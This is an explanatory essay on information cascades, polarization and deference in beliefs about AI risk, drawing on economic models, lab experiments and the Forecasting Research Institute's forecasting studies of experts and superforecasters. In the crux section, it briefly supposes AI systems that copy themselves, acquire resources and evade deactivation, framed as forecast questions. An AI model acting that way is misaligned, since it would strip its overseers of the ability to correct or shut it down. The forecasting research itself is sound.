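# Information cascades and polarization in beliefs about AI risk

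## How beliefs spread in a group: cascades, herding and polarization

People who have studied artificial intelligence for years disagree widely about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Some put the chance of human extinction, or a disaster on that scale, above one in five. Others, who read much of the same research and use the same products, put it below one in a thousand. The informal name for such an estimate is P(doom). People who give estimates may have different events or dates in mind, which explains part of the gap but can hardly explain a factor of a hundred or more.

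Few people have worked out on their own how risky AI is. A full answer would draw on machine learning, economics, military strategy, the history of technology and philosophy, and nobody is expert in all of these. So people take their estimates partly from colleagues they respect. They also spend much of their time with people who already agree with them. How much of the disagreement about AI risk comes from these habits, and how much from evidence?

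Three communities supply most of the public argument. AI safety researchers and their allies think catastrophe has a substantial probability, and many of them work at AI companies or at nonprofits that study the risk. Accelerationists think companies should build AI faster and under few restraints, and investors, founders and engineers are prominent among them. Skeptics think catastrophe is very unlikely, some because they doubt that present methods will lead to AI powerful enough to cause one, and others because they expect people to keep control of whatever the companies build. The groups overlap, since an accelerationist may think the danger is imaginary, or may accept that it is real and judge the benefits worth the risk. Some people in all three communities attribute their opponents' views to fashion, money or groupthink, and their own to the evidence.

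"Groupthink" covers several processes that the research literature names more exactly. Herding is any convergence of opinions or actions that comes from observing others, whether for information, reputation or belonging. Deference is the narrower case of adopting, or moving toward, someone else's estimate because that person seems to know better. Anyone who defers has in effect two beliefs. Their independent impression is what they would think from their own reading of the evidence, and their all-things-considered view is what they think after adjusting for the opinions of others. Most people who state a P(doom) do not say which one they are giving.

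### How a cascade forms

In an information cascade, people rationally follow earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so later choices add no information. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, described cascades independently. In both models, the group goes wrong surprisingly often, even though everyone reasons correctly from what they can see and nobody is timid, lazy or eager to fit in.

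*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) introduces the subject with the version that is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose that people take turns declaring in public whether some new technology is dangerous or safe, and that the two possibilities start out equally likely. Each person investigates privately and gets a signal, a hint that is right 70% of the time. The signals are independent given the truth, so one person getting a wrong signal doesn't make anyone else more likely to get one. Everyone hears all the earlier declarations, but nobody sees another person's signal. Each speaker wants only to be right, and follows their own signal if the two answers seem equally likely.

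Ann speaks first. If her signal points to danger, she believes "dangerous" with probability 0.70 and says so. Everyone can therefore infer her signal from what she says.

Bob speaks next. If his signal also points to danger, he has two signals on the same side, and by Bayes' rule his belief rises to

0.7 × 0.7 / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 0.845.

If his signal points to safety instead, it exactly offsets Ann's and leaves his belief at 0.5. He then goes with his own signal and says "safe". Either way, Bob's declaration also reveals his signal.

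Now suppose that Ann and Bob have both said "dangerous", and that Carol's investigation points to safety. She starts from 0.845 and adjusts for her own contrary signal:

0.49 × 0.3 / (0.49 × 0.3 + 0.09 × 0.7) = 0.147 / 0.210 = 0.70.

Carol still thinks danger is more likely than not, so she says "dangerous". She would have said the same if her signal had agreed with the others, so Dan, who speaks after her, learns nothing from her declaration. He is in the same position Carol was, as is every speaker after him, and nobody after Bob adds to the public evidence.

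Ann and Bob both get correct signals with probability 0.49 and both get mistaken ones with probability 0.09. In the remaining 42% of cases their signals disagree and cancel, which leaves Carol and Dan in the same position Ann and Bob started in. The chance that the eventual cascade is wrong is therefore 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 15.5%. On average, between three and four people speak from their own evidence before the cascade starts, and the chance that it has not started after ten speakers is just over 1%.

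If 101 people with the same 70% signals voted by secret ballot instead, without hearing one another, the majority would be wrong about once in 77,000 ballots. Together, people like Carol had the information needed for near-certainty, but they had no reason to reveal it. Banerjee uses the term "herd externality" for the harm that Carol does to everyone behind her by joining in, and he gives a starker example. A hundred people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. The shared starting odds favour A by 51 to 49, but 99 of the people have private signals in favour of B. The one person whose signal favours A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second person's signal cancels that choice, so the starting odds tip the balance and she goes to A as well, as does everyone after her.

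The members of the group in the worked example are not overconfident. An onlooker who hears a thousand people in a row say "dangerous" should be 84.5% sure that they are right, and 84.5% of such cascades are right. The mistake would be to treat the thousand statements as a thousand pieces of evidence, when they amount to only two. A belief that spread this way is still more likely to be true than one that a person formed alone, which would be right only 70% of the time. Learning that people copied a belief therefore helps us judge how much evidence supports it, but doesn't prove it false.

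The chance of a wrong cascade depends on the model's assumptions. It rises to 40% when signals are weak, right 55% of the time, and copying harms the group most on questions where each person has only a faint private hint. The chance also depends on the rule for ties. In the original 1992 model, a speaker who finds the answers equally likely tosses a coin, which partly hides Bob's signal from Carol. Under that rule, the chance of a wrong cascade is close to 25% when signals are right 70% of the time.

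A group can be wrong more often when the person who speaks first is slightly better informed than the rest. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed in 1992 that everyone else then follows the first speaker. Suppose Ann speaks first and is right 71% of the time, while everyone else is right 70% of the time. If Bob, who speaks second, disagrees with her, he does better to trust her judgment than his own, and so does everyone after him. The whole group then relies on Ann's signal alone and is wrong 29% of the time. If Ann is right only 69% of the time, Bob trusts his own signal, later speakers have more evidence to go on, and the error rate falls to about 20%. Bikhchandani and colleagues thought it plausible that the best-informed people do tend to go first, since they gain least from waiting for others. They noted that the reverse order might serve everyone better but was unlikely to arise on its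 own.

### Why a cascade breaks easily

Conformity based on punishment, or on the convenience of doing what others do, grows firmer as more people join, but a cascade does not, because its later members add no information. In the worked example, suppose a million people have said "dangerous", and then everyone receives a piece of news that points to safety as strongly as one private signal. Public belief drops from 0.845 to 0.70. If the next speaker's own signal points to safety, their belief is exactly 0.5, so they follow their signal and say "safe". One piece of news is therefore enough to end the cascade. In the coin-toss version, slightly weaker news would also be enough.

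Bikhchandani and colleagues offered a farming village in New Mexico as a possible example of a cascade. The share of growers planting a hybrid seed corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% by 1949, after the villagers had decided that the new corn tasted worse. The case is a loose fit, since growers can judge taste for themselves and imitation isn't needed to explain their decision. The paper also gives a more instructive computed example, in which signals are right 75% of the time and a cascade among a thousand people ends up correct 81% of the time. That rises to 86% if an average of one piece of public news arrives over that stretch, and to 98% with an average of ten.

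The AI field constantly produces public news, such as new systems, test results and accidents. If a community's view of AI risk were a pure cascade, it should swing often and with little provocation. That might describe some of the movement in people's timelines, their forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level. It is a poor description of a camp that has held the same position for a decade through a great deal of news. For such a camp, other explanations are a better place to start, including that its members have reasons they find good. However, news breaks a cascade only if people agree on what it implies, and concerned and skeptical people often draw opposite conclusions from the same test result.

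The model also assumes that nobody ever gets decisive evidence. If speakers occasionally receive signals strong enough to outweigh any crowd, they disagree with it, and the group eventually learns the truth. Bikhchandani and colleagues credit this general result to Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen. Decisive evidence about an AI catastrophe is scarce because the catastrophe has not happened. The model further assumes that people choose between a few fixed answers, but they often express beliefs about AI as numbers.

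### What people do in the laboratory

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran the best-known test, published in 1997 as *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. They used two urns, one with two light balls and a dark one, the other with two dark balls and a light one. The experimenters picked an urn at random, and six participants took turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back, and guessing which urn it came from. Everyone heard each guess, but nobody else saw the ball. A correct guess earned two dollars. A single draw points to the right urn two times in three, so if the first two guesses match, the third participant should make the same guess whichever ball they draw. In the basic version, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which earlier guesses made one possible. Some settled on the wrong urn, as the theory predicts.

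Later studies tested whether participants copied others because of Bayesian reasoning. *Informational cascades in the laboratory* (Huck and Oechssler, 1999) found little sign of it in a new experiment. The rule "follow your own signal" explained people's choices much better. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled data from 13 experiments and found that, contrary to the popular picture of herding, people followed others too rarely. On average, participants went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded two to one, although they would have maximized their earnings by switching whenever the odds were better than even. In the Anderson and Holt design, a third participant whose ball contradicts two matching earlier choices faces odds of exactly two to one, which may be why cascades there were common but far from universal.

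Researchers disagree about the size of this stubbornness. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on Weizsäcker's *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, objected that he had estimated the quality of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had told participants the true figures. They redid the analysis with those figures on a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions. They found that participants were equally likely to keep or abandon their own signal when the chance that it was wrong reached 61%, compared with 68% in Weizsäcker's analysis. Participants chose correctly 60% of the time when they should have followed others and 92% of the time when they should have trusted their own signal. Their mistakes cost them little money, as they collected 87% of the available earnings when they should have followed others and 93% when they should have trusted their signal.

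People copy others less than the model predicts, and the group benefits because each person who follows their own evidence reveals a little private information. Cascades in the laboratory start later than predicted, and short ones often collapse. These results may not carry over to AI risk, because every participant in the experiments has a ball as private evidence and knows exactly how strong that evidence is. Someone new to arguments about AI risk may feel they have no evidence of their own, and would then naturally defer to others.

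The evidence is mixed on whether listeners notice when agreement isn't independent. *Agenda setting and The Emperor's New Clothes* (Richardson, Davis and Keil, 2023) reviews experiments in which several informants all name the same urn, either aloud in turn or each in private to the participant. Private answers are better evidence because the informants couldn't have copied one another, but participants trusted both kinds equally. When asked directly which was more informative, 35 to 40% chose each and a quarter were indifferent. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reported that people were as confident in a conclusion that many sources had drawn from one original as in one that rested on independent originals. That finding may not be solid, since the *The Illusion of Consensus* entry in FORRT's catalogue of psychology replications records only one attempt to repeat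 it, which failed.

Richardson and colleagues suspected that urn experiments were a poor test because people are used to reasoning about informants who have friends, rivals and reputations. Their participants read about a team of five engineers choosing between two model airplanes. Four engineers privately preferred the blue design, but the one who preferred the yellow voted first, aloud. Some participants also read that this first voter was very popular. Participants understood that an early vote and a popular voter could pull the others' public votes away from their private opinions, and they trusted a unanimous vote only to the extent that they thought it reflected what the team really believed. Taken with the urn studies, this suggests that people more readily suspect others of agreeing to please someone than of sincerely copying them, and an information cascade consists entirely of sincere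 copying.

### Stated probabilities, and evidence counted twice

Yes-or-no declarations hide how confident the speaker is. Carol, at 70% confidence, says "dangerous", just as she would at 93%. If she had to state a probability, Dan could infer her signal from it, and no cascade would form. Bikhchandani and colleagues argue more generally that where people can choose from a continuous range, and a small change in belief leads to a small change in action, each action reveals the signal behind it, and late speakers come close to the truth. On this account, the habit of trading numerical estimates, which is common among people who worry about AI, ought to protect them from cascades.

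It protects them if listeners know which signals each number already includes. In the example, every signal of danger multiplies the odds by 7/3 and every signal of safety divides them by 7/3, so a correct belief depends only on the difference between the number of danger signals and the number of safety signals. Bob's 84.5% already includes Ann's signal, so a listener who treats her 70% and his 84.5% as separate findings counts her signal twice.

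The error compounds quickly. In the table below, Ann and Bob happen to get mistaken signals of danger, and everyone after them gets a correct signal of safety. One column shows what each person would say if each signal counted once, and the other shows what they say if every speaker treats all the earlier estimates as independent.

| Speaker | Private signal | Probability of danger, each signal counted once | Probability of danger, earlier estimates taken as independent |
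|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | danger | 70% | 70% |
| Bob | danger | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Carol | safety | 70% | 84.5% |
| Dan | safety | 50% | 96.7% |
| Eve | safety | 30% | 99.9% |

By the time Eve speaks, three of the five signals point to safety, yet she is almost certain of danger. This failure is worse than a cascade, in which the public belief stops at a modest level and stays fragile. Here the belief grows toward certainty, and new evidence of ordinary strength can no longer shift it. Eyster and Rabin model such naive followers in *Rational and Naive Herding*. These followers give too much weight to whoever moved early, become fully confident even when wrong, and on average can end up worse off than if they had watched no one.

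Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, tested whether people reason this way, using a task that required no probability theory. Each participant received a private whole number, saw the entries of earlier participants, and tried to enter the sum of all the private numbers so far, including their own. When people moved one at a time, the correct method was to add their own number to the latest entry, and 75% did so. Most of the others over-counted. Participants earned 76% of the maximum, slightly more than the 71% they would have earned by ignoring everyone else.

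The experimenters then let people move four at a time. Each of the four second-round entries should include all four first-round numbers. Someone in the third round who adds up the second-round entries therefore counts every first-round number four times, and has to subtract the first-round total three times to correct the sum. Participants made a subtraction of this kind in about 35% of the clearest cases and 16% overall. Most games ended with entries about ten times too far from zero, and on average people would have done better to enter their own number and ignore the rest.

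Adding up numbers is very different from judging an argument, and the three economists allow that people might be either more or less careful in ordinary life. But the second arrangement is more realistic. Researchers rarely hear opinions one at a time. They hear from many colleagues at once, most of whom have been listening to the same few predecessors, and they have no record of who heard what. *Learning to Unlearn* (2025), a theoretical paper on whether education can correct such mistakes, cites field and laboratory evidence that people give redundant information too much weight. A community that trades all-things-considered estimates and then averages them as if they were independent impressions risks this error, whether the estimates are high or low.

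### Discussion among people who already agree

Real communities start out leaning toward one view, and discussion among like-minded people tends to make their views more extreme. Psychologists have studied this effect, called group polarization, since the 1960s.

In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie ran an experiment on group discussion with 63 ordinary citizens from two Colorado cities, Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. They formed five small groups in each city, screening participants so that each group would share its city's leaning. Each person first recorded an opinion, privately and anonymously on a numerical scale, on whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming, whether employers should practise affirmative action, and whether states should allow civil unions for same-sex couples. The groups then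 discussed each question and tried to agree on a verdict. Afterwards each person privately recorded their opinions again.

The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three questions and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, so the two cities moved further apart. Opinions within most groups also became more alike, so that people who had started with doubts or some sympathy for the other side tended to lose them. The second set of answers was anonymous, so embarrassment in front of the group cannot be the whole explanation, and people seem to have changed their minds after a short conversation with strangers.

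Psychologists have proposed two mechanisms for group polarization. The simpler one is that group members mostly share arguments for the side they already favor. Suppose that each of six people knows four arguments for a position and one against it, all of them different, so each starts with three more arguments for than against. After they talk, everyone has heard twenty-four arguments for and six against, a margin of eighteen, and everyone is more convinced. Each person has responded reasonably to the arguments they heard, but they haven't heard the good opposing arguments known to people outside the group.

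The other mechanism is comparison with peers. People like to see themselves as holding whatever attitude their group admires, at least as firmly as others do. Before the discussion, members often underestimate how committed the others are. When they find out, some take a more extreme position to keep their standing relative to the group. This can happen without any arguments, so researchers can separate the two mechanisms by showing people one another's positions without the reasons, or the reasons without the positions. Daniel Isenberg reviewed the experiments in 1986 and found support for both mechanisms, with larger effects for arguments.

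Some shifts toward the extreme are justified. Three people who each reach 70% from independent signals should leave a frank conversation at about 93%. If all three reached 70% by reading the same essay, they should stay there. The Colorado study cannot settle which case applied to its groups, because its questions about treaties and civil unions had no answer key. The researchers could measure how far opinions moved, but not whether they moved toward the truth.

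Unlike the participants in the Colorado study, whom the researchers placed in groups, people choose whether to join a community of AI safety researchers or of accelerationists, usually because they already find its arguments convincing. A large difference between two communities may therefore reflect who joined more than what happened to members afterwards. Only measurements of the same people over time can separate the two effects.

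### Distance, dislike and misjudged peers

"Polarization" has two other meanings in the AI debate. Belief polarization means that two groups' beliefs move further apart. In Colorado it resulted from group polarization on both sides at once, but it can also happen without any discussion, for example if the groups trust different sources. Affective polarization means that dislike and distrust grow between groups, which can happen without any change in belief. Two camps' risk estimates might stay at 1% and 20% for years while their members go from arguing over lunch to refusing to share a stage. Estimates can also converge among people who have stopped speaking to each other. Dislike still affects beliefs in the longer run, because people discount evidence from those they distrust. In some theoretical models, that alone is enough to keep two research groups' beliefs apart.

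Pluralistic ignorance is a different failure, in which members of a group misjudge what the others privately believe. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of the research, stresses that the group is confidently mistaken about itself rather than unsure. An early case comes from a survey of American college students that Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport published in 1931. Most white fraternity members told the researchers in private that they had no objection to admitting members of racial minorities, but they consistently voted to exclude them because each thought most of the others objected.

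People usually misjudge opinion in a large group because they judge it by the most visible members, who are seldom typical. Prison guards and inmates both overestimated how hard-line their own side was, apparently because the hard-liners on each side had made themselves its spokesmen. Students at Vassar, a college with a liberal reputation, overestimated how liberal their peers were, and the researcher who studied them blamed a vocal minority. The review finds that mainstream and social media also overrepresent extreme views. Much of the argument about AI takes place online, where someone who puts P(doom) at 4% and feels unsure about it has little reason to post.

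In small groups, the cause can instead be that people watch one another too closely. For example, when a whole class is lost in a lecture, each student sees that nobody else is asking questions, concludes that the others understand, and keeps quiet.

Pluralistic ignorance and a cascade can look identical from outside, since in both everyone says the same thing. In the cascade, Carol sincerely believes "dangerous", at 70%, even though her independent impression points the other way. The fraternity members, in a case of pluralistic ignorance, voted for a view they did not privately hold. A confidential survey of beliefs would reveal their situation but miss Carol's, unless it included a question about what she would have thought had she never heard Ann or Bob.

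### Telling the explanations apart

In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues listed criteria for identifying a cascade. People act in sequence, combining private information with what they see others do, and nothing else forces them to conform. The resulting behaviour is fragile and has little to do with the merits of the choice. Few real disputes can be checked cleanly against these criteria, and the one over AI can't be, because people speak in no fixed order, explain their reasoning at length, and have jobs and friendships that depend on their answers. Five questions are still worth asking of any community, whichever side it is on.

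1. Does opinion follow the order of speaking? If people copy, the views of those who spoke early or with most prestige should predict the views of those who came later, and a different opening speaker should have led to a different consensus. If people judge separately, the order should not matter. History runs only once, so outside an experiment this is hard to show.

2. Do private and public views differ? A gap between what people say under their own names and what they say in confidence points to reputation or to pluralistic ignorance. The absence of a gap does not clear a group of copying, for the reason that Carol illustrates.

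3. Does the spread of opinion shrink without a gain in accuracy? Honest pooling of evidence brings estimates closer together and also closer to the truth. Imitation brings them closer together and may do nothing more. On catastrophe itself nobody can yet score the answers, so the test works only on nearer questions, such as what AI systems will be able to do by a given date.

4. Are the errors correlated? People who judge independently miss in different directions and their misses partly cancel. If nearly everyone in a community was wrong on the same side, their many forecasts were worth far fewer than their number suggests. This holds for a community that expected too little of AI as much as for one that expected too much.

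5. Would common evidence explain the same pattern? Common evidence is public information that moves many people the same way without any of them copying another. When a laboratory releases a system that does something new, thousands of people may revise their forecasts in the same week, in the same direction and by similar amounts, each of them alone at a desk. That looks just like herding in a chart of average opinion. It can even produce correlated errors, if the news was misleading. To tell the two apart one needs to know when each person moved, what they had read by then, and whether those who had seen the evidence but not their colleagues' reactions moved as far as the rest.

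## Experts and superforecasters who argued for months and did not converge

If people hold their views on AI risk mainly because the people around them do, months of argument with capable opponents should shift those views. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make predictions more accurate, paid participants to have such arguments in 2022 and again in 2023. Both times, the two sides finished nearly as far apart as they had started.

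Most of the less worried participants were superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research popularized the term, worked on both studies. Superforecasters are a useful comparison group because they are skilled at prediction and usually don't work in AI. But their record mostly covers questions that resolve within two years, and nobody has a record on questions about 2100.

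### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Bridget Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in a summary written with the institute; another of the institute's summaries reverses the two figures. The experts ranged from well-published AI researchers to graduate students in synthetic biology and think-tank staff who study existential risk in general. Tetlock's team asked participants for at least three hours a week over three or four months and promised them between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy (*Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, 2022).

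Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They later worked in mixed teams of experts and superforecasters. Each team agreed on a forecast and wrote a shared page with the strongest argument for it, the case for plausible higher and lower numbers, and the points on which members still disagreed.

The organizers could not pay forecasters in 2022 for accuracy on questions that resolve in 2100, so for distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also predict what other participants will say and earn more for guessing well. They also rewarded persuasion, favoring written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

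The table gives the median forecasts for AI from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). "Catastrophe" here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| By 2100 | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Four months of discussion did little to produce or change these numbers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, that neither side materially moved the other's views.

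The experts were also more pessimistic than the superforecasters about other dangers, including nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the gap was much wider for AI. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives median probabilities of human extinction from any cause by 2100 of 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. Williams reports that when the organizers asked what year humanity would die out, the median expert answered 6261 and the median superforecaster 15,000. The disagreement about AI may therefore partly reflect a broader disagreement about how fragile civilization is, or a tendency for people who think a danger is serious to make a career of studying it.

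Members of each group also disagreed widely with one another. The median superforecaster put the probability of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million, but the lowest estimate was zero and the highest, in the first round, was 21.9%.

Readers of the results quickly suggested that the two sides had failed to converge because they had barely engaged with each other. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had not really encountered the arguments that AI could cause human extinction before, and that a couple of months discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. One participant, Damien Laird, reported that team discussion tailed off over the months. Another, Peter McCluskey, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. McCluskey, who was on the worried side, also admitted to being "unprepared to explain why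 I thought AI was underhyped in 2022". After long exposure to LessWrong, an online forum where concern about AI is common, McCluskey had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent advances were hype.

### Eight weeks in 2023

Rosenberg and colleagues designed the second study partly to test these complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's position fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. It ran through April and May 2023 with 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants.

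The researchers picked the skeptics from tournament participants who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, had given good reasons and had been pleasant to work with. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. To find the concerned participants, the researchers began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was paying for the study and had long funded AI safety work. They then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and among generalists at research groups such as Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Several of the concerned participants also had strong forecasting records.

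The participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or world output below a trillion dollars a year. A disaster that killed half of humanity would not count if the survivors recovered.

The skeptics prepared by reading *The Most Important Century*, an essay series by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, arguing that AI could transform the world within decades. Most of them also attended question sessions with specialists on AI risk. Participants from both sides debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with one opponent, in which they had to summarize the other's views. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The median skeptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

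| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The concerned group's median forecast was 250 times the skeptics' median at the start and about 170 times at the end. Skeptics differed from one another by even larger factors. Their highest final forecast was 20,000 times their lowest, and was close to the lowest forecast in the concerned group.

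The debate contributed little even to the small convergence. Among the concerned participants, six lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six cited the political response to AI. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and regulators and the public were starting to pay attention. One participant went from 60% to 30% partly because a slowdown in AI research now looked more achievable. Everyone could see this evidence, and it would probably have moved these three even if they had never talked to the skeptics. Only one of the six cited something closer to the dispute itself, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

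Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap: the sides misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or disagreed about matters much broader than AI.

The evidence is moderately against the first. In a closing survey, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of the other's case mostly matched what the other group wrote. Seven skeptics and six concerned participants were satisfied with the other group, while one skeptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied, and some participants still felt misunderstood.

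A reader of the institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, noticed one argument that the skeptics had left out. Concerned participants had written that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. The skeptics' leading argument, that extinction requires many things to go wrong, had the same form and the opposite conclusion. The two arguments can produce very different estimates, as an example with invented numbers shows. If extinction takes ten independent steps, each 50% likely, the probability that all ten happen is about 0.1%, the skeptics' median. If survival instead takes three independent successes, each 90% likely, the probability that at least one fails is 27%, near the concerned median. Two people could accept each other's logic and still end up this far apart if each thought the other had multiplied the probabilities of the wrong set of events.

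### How to score a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger matter in dispute. Participants and staff came up with about 250 candidates, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. Everyone spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of them, and around an hour on each of the four that got closer study.

Rosenberg and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a nearly perfect crux. One person puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1%, and another puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI sets off explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They disagree only about the chance of that growth, which the first puts at 1% and the second at 44%. In 2030 they will know whether it happened, and they will then agree about the risk of extinction.

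Real cruxes are much weaker, so the researchers needed a way to score them. Their measure for a single person is how much uncertainty the answer would remove on average. The calculation uses entropy, which is zero for someone who is certain and highest for someone at 50%. With logarithms to base 10, the entropy of a probability p is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

A person might put the chance of existential catastrophe at 20%, and the chance that AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. If that happens, the person's estimate of catastrophe will rise to 28%. If it doesn't, the estimate will fall to 15.7%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 20%, as it must be if the person's beliefs are consistent.

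Uncertainty now: H(0.20) = 0.2173

Expected uncertainty in 2030: 0.35 × H(0.28) + 0.65 × H(0.157) = 0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1887 = 0.2128

Value of the question: 0.2173 − 0.2128 = 0.0045

Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all 0.2173. The question is worth about 2% of that maximum, which makes it one of the better questions by the study's standards. Each participant's most informative question was worth 5.3% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median skeptic.

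A second measure is how much closer together two people, one from each side, should expect to be once they learn the answer to a question. The best question on this measure was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading systems can replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation. For a typical pair, learning the answer should shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

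The table shows the results for five questions. "Value" is how much each question is worth to members of the group, expressed as a median share of the crystal ball's worth.

| Question, to be settled by 2030 | Chance (concerned) | Chance (skeptics) | Value (concerned) | Value (skeptics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0.00% |
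| Two major powers are at declared war for a year or more | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| METR or a similar group finds the abilities described above | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster's estimate of AI extinction reaches 5% | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The two sides expected different things from the 2020s. The concerned group gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before release, and the skeptics gave 10%. But learning the answer to that question, or to the one about growth, would not have changed the median member's view of 2100 in either group. The second explanation therefore accounts for little of the gap, at least when each question is taken alone. Participants never forecast how their views would change if several surprises happened together.

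Arithmetic also limits how much a skeptic can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. If METR reported those abilities, the median skeptic would move to 1%, a tenfold increase that would still leave most of the gap.

### Whose change of mind counts

For each group, the most informative question that would be resolved by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned participants' question was about Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, who all work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. If at least three of them halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%. The skeptics' question was whether the median estimate among the tournament's superforecasters would rise from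 0.4% to at least 5%. If it did, the median skeptic's estimate would rise to 1%.

These answers look like deference. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people may want to agree with their peers, or may reason that if someone whose judgment they trust has changed their view, important new information must have emerged. They think the second explanation is more likely, but their data can't distinguish between the two.

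They also conclude that both groups trust authorities similar to themselves much more than the other side's. The table seems to support this, since the alignment researchers' change of mind had no informational value for the skeptics. The comparison is lopsided, though, because both questions are about whether one side's authorities will move toward the other side. A skeptic at 0.1% already thinks 20% is far too high, and so learns little from hearing that someone has come down from 20% to 10%. It would have been fairer to also test how the skeptics would respond if alignment researchers became much *more* worried, but no question on the list covered this.

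Even with that caveat, the finding matters for how a community handles evidence. It is sensible to change your mind when respected colleagues change theirs. But if most of those colleagues do the same, each may notice a piece of evidence and wait for the others to react. The group's view could stay the same for a long time and then change suddenly.

### Near-agreement over a thousand years

The two groups were much closer on whether AI would eventually do great harm. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a broader set of outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction caused by AI, a halving of the population because of misaligned AI, or average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that at least one of these would happen, and the median skeptic 30%.

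The question had both a later deadline and a broader definition of disaster, so it isn't obvious which of the two brought the groups' forecasts together. Answers to another question suggest that the later deadline was much of the reason. Participants forecast the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, a far broader event than existential catastrophe, and the medians were still far apart, at 32% and 1%.

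Both sides thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The skeptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. The two groups disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic in 2450. Skeptics thought that a long tail of tasks would still need people, that AI would need physical as well as mental abilities to do severe harm, and that society would respond to early damage.

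The word "skeptic" can mislead here, because several of these people considered their own numbers alarming. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The third explanation, different expectations about the longer run, fits this evidence much better than the first two. The study attributes those different expectations to the groups' different starting pictures of the world. Skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the fate of other species, such as the large mammals that vanished from most continents after humans arrived.

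### What happened to the short-range forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). The experts and the superforecasters did about equally well. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change.

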